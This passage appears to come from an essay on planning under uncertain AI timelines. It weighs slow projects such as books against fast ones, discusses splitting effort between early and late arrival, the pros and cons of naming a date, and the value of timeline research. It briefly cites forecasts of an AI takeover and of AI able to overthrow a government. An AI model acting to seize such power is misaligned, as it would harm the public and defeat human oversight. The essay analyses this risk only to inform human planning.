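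He also warns against waiting for the date to become clear, which he expects to happen only when the events are upon us and only crude responses are still possible. Waiting for an early milestone is risky too, because it can leave less time than the published medians suggest. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put his median for the Automated Coder about three years before his median for AGI. But his median for the gap between them was only about 15 months, because both distributions have long tails and the difference between two medians is not the median difference. A government that planned to start work when the Automated Coder arrived, counting on three years, would have even odds of getting 15 months or less by Lifland's estimates.

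### What a slow project is worth

To compare projects under this much uncertainty, we can add up the good that each would do over the possible arrival dates:

$$V = \sum_i p_i\,b_i$$

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance that AI arrives in period *i*, and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much good the project does in that case. If a project takes *L* years to have any effect, and after that does the same amount of good, *B*, whenever AI arrives, its value is

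$$V = B \times P(\text{arrival after } L \text{ years})$$

Ord uses the example of a book, which he estimates takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord once thought he had too little time left to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it will remain their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

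The forecasts of November 2026 are much less favourable to the book. In his interview with Patel, Christiano gave superintelligence "maybe a 1/3 chance" of arriving within a year if development does not slow. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. He expects such a system to lead quickly to AI that is better than people at everything. We might read his view as roughly an 80% chance within two years.

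The table compares the book with a project that takes one year to have an effect. "Ord's rate" means a chance of about 4.4% a year, which adds up to one in five over five years. The last column shows how much more good the book would have to do than the one-year project to be the better choice, if both finished in time.

| Chance of arrival | Value the one-year project keeps | Value the book keeps | How much better the book must be |
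|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's rate throughout | 96% | 80% | 1.2 times |
| 33% in the first year, then Ord's rate | 67% | 56% | 1.2 times |
| 33% in the first year, 80% within two years, then Ord's rate | 67% | 17% | 3.8 times |
| 33% every year | 67% | 13% | 5.1 times |

Raising the first-year risk from 4.4% to 33% makes the book much less valuable, but it reduces the value of both projects by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the choice between them. That choice depends on the risk between the first year and the fifth. Someone who accepts Christiano's one-year forecast therefore also needs to estimate how high the risk would still be if 2027 passes without a catastrophe. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, but a book begun in November 2026 would not have its effect until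 late 2031.

These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Suppose there is an even chance that companies or governments will slow it enough to push arrival beyond five years, and that otherwise the risk of arrival is 33% every year. The book then keeps 57% of its value and has to be only 1.5 times as good as the one-year project to be worth choosing. A planner who ignores the chance of a slowdown will abandon too many long projects.

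People can also make a slow project less risky by having it deliver some benefits early. If the risk of catastrophe is 33% a year, a five-year project that delivers a fifth of its benefit at the end of each year keeps 35% of its value on average, compared with 13% if all the benefit comes at the end. For example, an author could publish a book's main arguments as essays while writing it.

### Early and late arrival

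So far, the calculation has assumed that a finished project does the same good whenever AI arrives. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that the value of work depends on how early it is done. Someone who works on a specific danger decades in advance may choose the wrong one, because distant dangers are hard to foresee, or may solve a problem that other researchers would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research done that early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. But recruiting people or correcting a movement's direction could be worth ten times as much if done early, because the benefits accumulate. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before.

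He recommended spending more of the next decade on building up the movement and more of the decades after that on specific research. That decade ended in 2024, so by his timetable specific research should already be taking over. The survey he relied on gave 2040 as the median date for roughly human-level AI, which was then 26 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now only 12 years away.

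Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason for starting work sooner, which Ord accepted in a note at the end of his article. If AI arrives early, only the people already working on the danger can help, whereas many more will have had time to work on it if AI arrives late. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. On that assumption, an extra year of one researcher's time adds ten times as much to the chance of solving the problem if the total will be 100 researcher-years than if it will be 1,000.

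He compared AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with AI arriving "later", in the 50 years after that. The value of extra work on the soon case, relative to the later one, is

$$\frac{v_{\text{soon}}}{v_{\text{later}}} = \frac{p_{\text{soon}}}{p_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{soon}}}{n_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{soon}}}$$

The first ratio compares the probabilities of the two cases. The second compares how relevant today's work will be in each, and the third compares the total work that each problem will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though the soon case was much less likely.

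His second model assumes that work attracts more work. If researchers raise the total work done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on, so an extra year of work has the most effect on problems that have had little work. By the median estimate, the later case had already received three times as much work as the soon one. The value of work on the soon case relative to the later one is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable.

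Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and warned that another person's estimates could reverse the answer. The lowest estimates for the first model multiply to about 0.1 and the highest to about 150. This is weak support for any particular split, but a good reason not to ignore an early date merely because it is unlikely.

The same assumption about doublings can show how to divide a budget. Suppose we have 100 units of work to divide between preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival, and each kind of preparation helps only in its own case. The best division depends on what other people will do later:

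| Situation | Units for early arrival if its chance is 20% | Units if its chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else will do any work | 20 | 50 |
| Others will later do 300 units for late arrival | 80 | 100 |
| Others will do 300, and each unit we spend on late arrival grows to five | 32 | 80 |

In the first row, effort is divided according to the probabilities. Accounting for help from later workers shifts today's effort strongly towards early arrival, and accounting for growth reverses much of that shift. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people who agree on the date can reasonably want to divide effort very differently.

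The model may overstate the value of some kinds of preparation for a very early date, because it assumes that extra work always helps a little. Perhaps no safety research begun now could succeed by 2027. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it that year, and wants more time. On that view, the most useful way to prepare for early arrival is to delay it. Constantin reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because thieves could steal the results. Christiano thinks developers need at least several months to fix their security, and possibly six to 12. A delay would also shift probability from early arrival to late arrival, which would raise the value of every slow project.

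A project that grows slowly can be a poor choice if AI arrives in 2028 but an excellent one if it arrives in 2038. Growth of 30% a year, for example, would multiply a movement's size by 1.7 in two years and by 23 in twelve. Ord's 2026 essay gives examples of slow projects that grew. In 2009, he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities and now has more than 10,000 members. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose successes, though, and most new organisations don't grow like this.

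The world would also be different by then. Ord imagines transformative AI arriving in 2035, when we don't know who will be president and different companies might be in the lead. China might have built a strong chip industry or invaded Taiwan, and AI might have caused double-digit unemployment. Laws that have no chance today might pass easily. He therefore advises people planning for a late date to avoid tailoring their work to today's politics or compromising their values to please whoever is in charge now.

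Ord thinks governments and universities should hedge more against early arrival, by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be going beyond hedging and betting on an early date. In his summer interview, he said individuals need not hedge at all. He thinks someone who can achieve something now should do it, and someone with a rare chance to spend ten years building an institution should take it, as long as people don't all make the same bet. He also warned that people may avoid slow projects because they would feel foolish if AI arrived first, even when the project was the best choice given what they knew.

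Mowshowitz proposes two tests for a plan: it should not depend on having time beyond 2027, and it should still work or have a fallback if the crucial events take longer. A book that takes five years to write fails the first test, while an emergency campaign aimed only at 2027 probably fails the second. A foundation that funds both can pass, so it makes more sense to apply the tests to all of a funder's or government's work than to each project.

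### For and against naming a date

Forecasters who name a year give people something definite to plan for and argue about. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. Readers can compare their scenario with events, as the team itself later did, which they can't do with a warning that AI will be dangerous "eventually".

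A date also conveys urgency and can help people act together. In November, Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and used it to call for an industry-wide pause. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Few companies want to stop alone, so a shared belief that superintelligence could arrive next year might make agreement easier.

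People tend to treat a predicted date as a promise. Ord writes that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. In March, Ord expected its critics to use the passing of 2027 against everyone who had warned about AI. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been only their most likely year.

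Even accurate reporting of a single number can mislead. According to Lifland in the AXRP interview, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved back two years, to 2030, while his most likely year had stayed around 2028 or 2029. He still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. A journalist could truthfully have reported either that the forecast had slipped or that it had hardly changed. Then in November 2026 the forecasters announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". People who had dismissed the scenario because its dates moved back were wrong to treat that revision as a refutation.

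The new forecast runs the same risk. Even if Lifland and colleagues' probabilities are exactly right, there is a 35–65% chance that 2027 will end without AI that can automate all white-collar work, in which case many people will say the forecasters were wrong. Christiano's forecast of a takeover has a 90% chance of looking like a false alarm after a year. Cotton-Barratt saw the same difficulty in 2015. When an unlikely early danger doesn't arrive, people tend to conclude that its probability was close to zero, and may then pay less attention to the later danger.

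Naming a date can therefore help by adding urgency if AI arrives early, and do harm by damaging credibility if it arrives late. If early arrival has a one-in-five chance, the benefit has to be at least four times the harm for naming a date to be worthwhile. At even odds, the benefit only has to equal the harm. People who expect AI very soon have a better case for naming a year than Ord does, although if they are wrong, others will lose credibility too.

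Ord's alternative is to say "we don't know". This is honest, but an official who hears it may do nothing, which is the complacency Ord warns about. Forecasters can instead give a probability over a stated period, as in the volcano example. A mayor who hears "20% next year" has a reason to prepare and can't fairly call the warning false if the year is quiet. News reports can convey this kind of forecast. The headline of Constantin's report on Christiano gave a risk of about 10% over the next year. The EconoTimes headline on Christiano's three-year odds also included the condition that AI labs fail to take proactive steps.

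### Does more research on timelines change decisions?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people spend too much time on timelines. They say the danger is already high and close enough to justify action, and that a good plan should work across a wide range of dates. In their experience, people drop promising projects because someone's median forecast changed slightly, then lose months looking for faster projects that turn out to be worse.

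They are right about decisions that would be the same for every plausible date. A company that should fix its security whether superintelligence is one year away or ten doesn't need a better forecast before it starts. But some large choices depend on the date. Mowshowitz quotes Christiano's view that it is "an urgent priority" to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or 12 months away. If better security takes six to 12 months to build, developers with a year might finish it in time without stopping AI development, but developers with three months could not.

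An example shows when research on timelines is worth funding. Suppose a crash programme would do 10 units of good if AI arrives before 2028 and 2 units if it arrives later, while a slow programme would do 1 unit and 8 units. The crash programme is better if the chance of early arrival is above 40%. Someone who raises their estimate of that chance from 5% to 15% will still choose the slow programme. But 40% lies within the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave, so forecasters at opposite ends of that range would choose different programmes. Knowing in advance whether AI will arrive before 2028 would be worth 3.6 units to someone who gives early arrival a 40% chance, but only 0.45 units to someone who gives it 5%.

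Some research could narrow the disagreement over timing, though none will reveal the true date. Lifland told AXRP that the most important number for a fast intelligence explosion is how quickly AI's research judgement improves as models become more capable, and that almost nobody had studied this publicly. Researchers could study it by testing how well models predict experimental results. They could also study the step that Tadepalli questions, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that masters other fields. If that step is slow, as sceptics expect, a five-year project is worth much more than the November forecasts imply.
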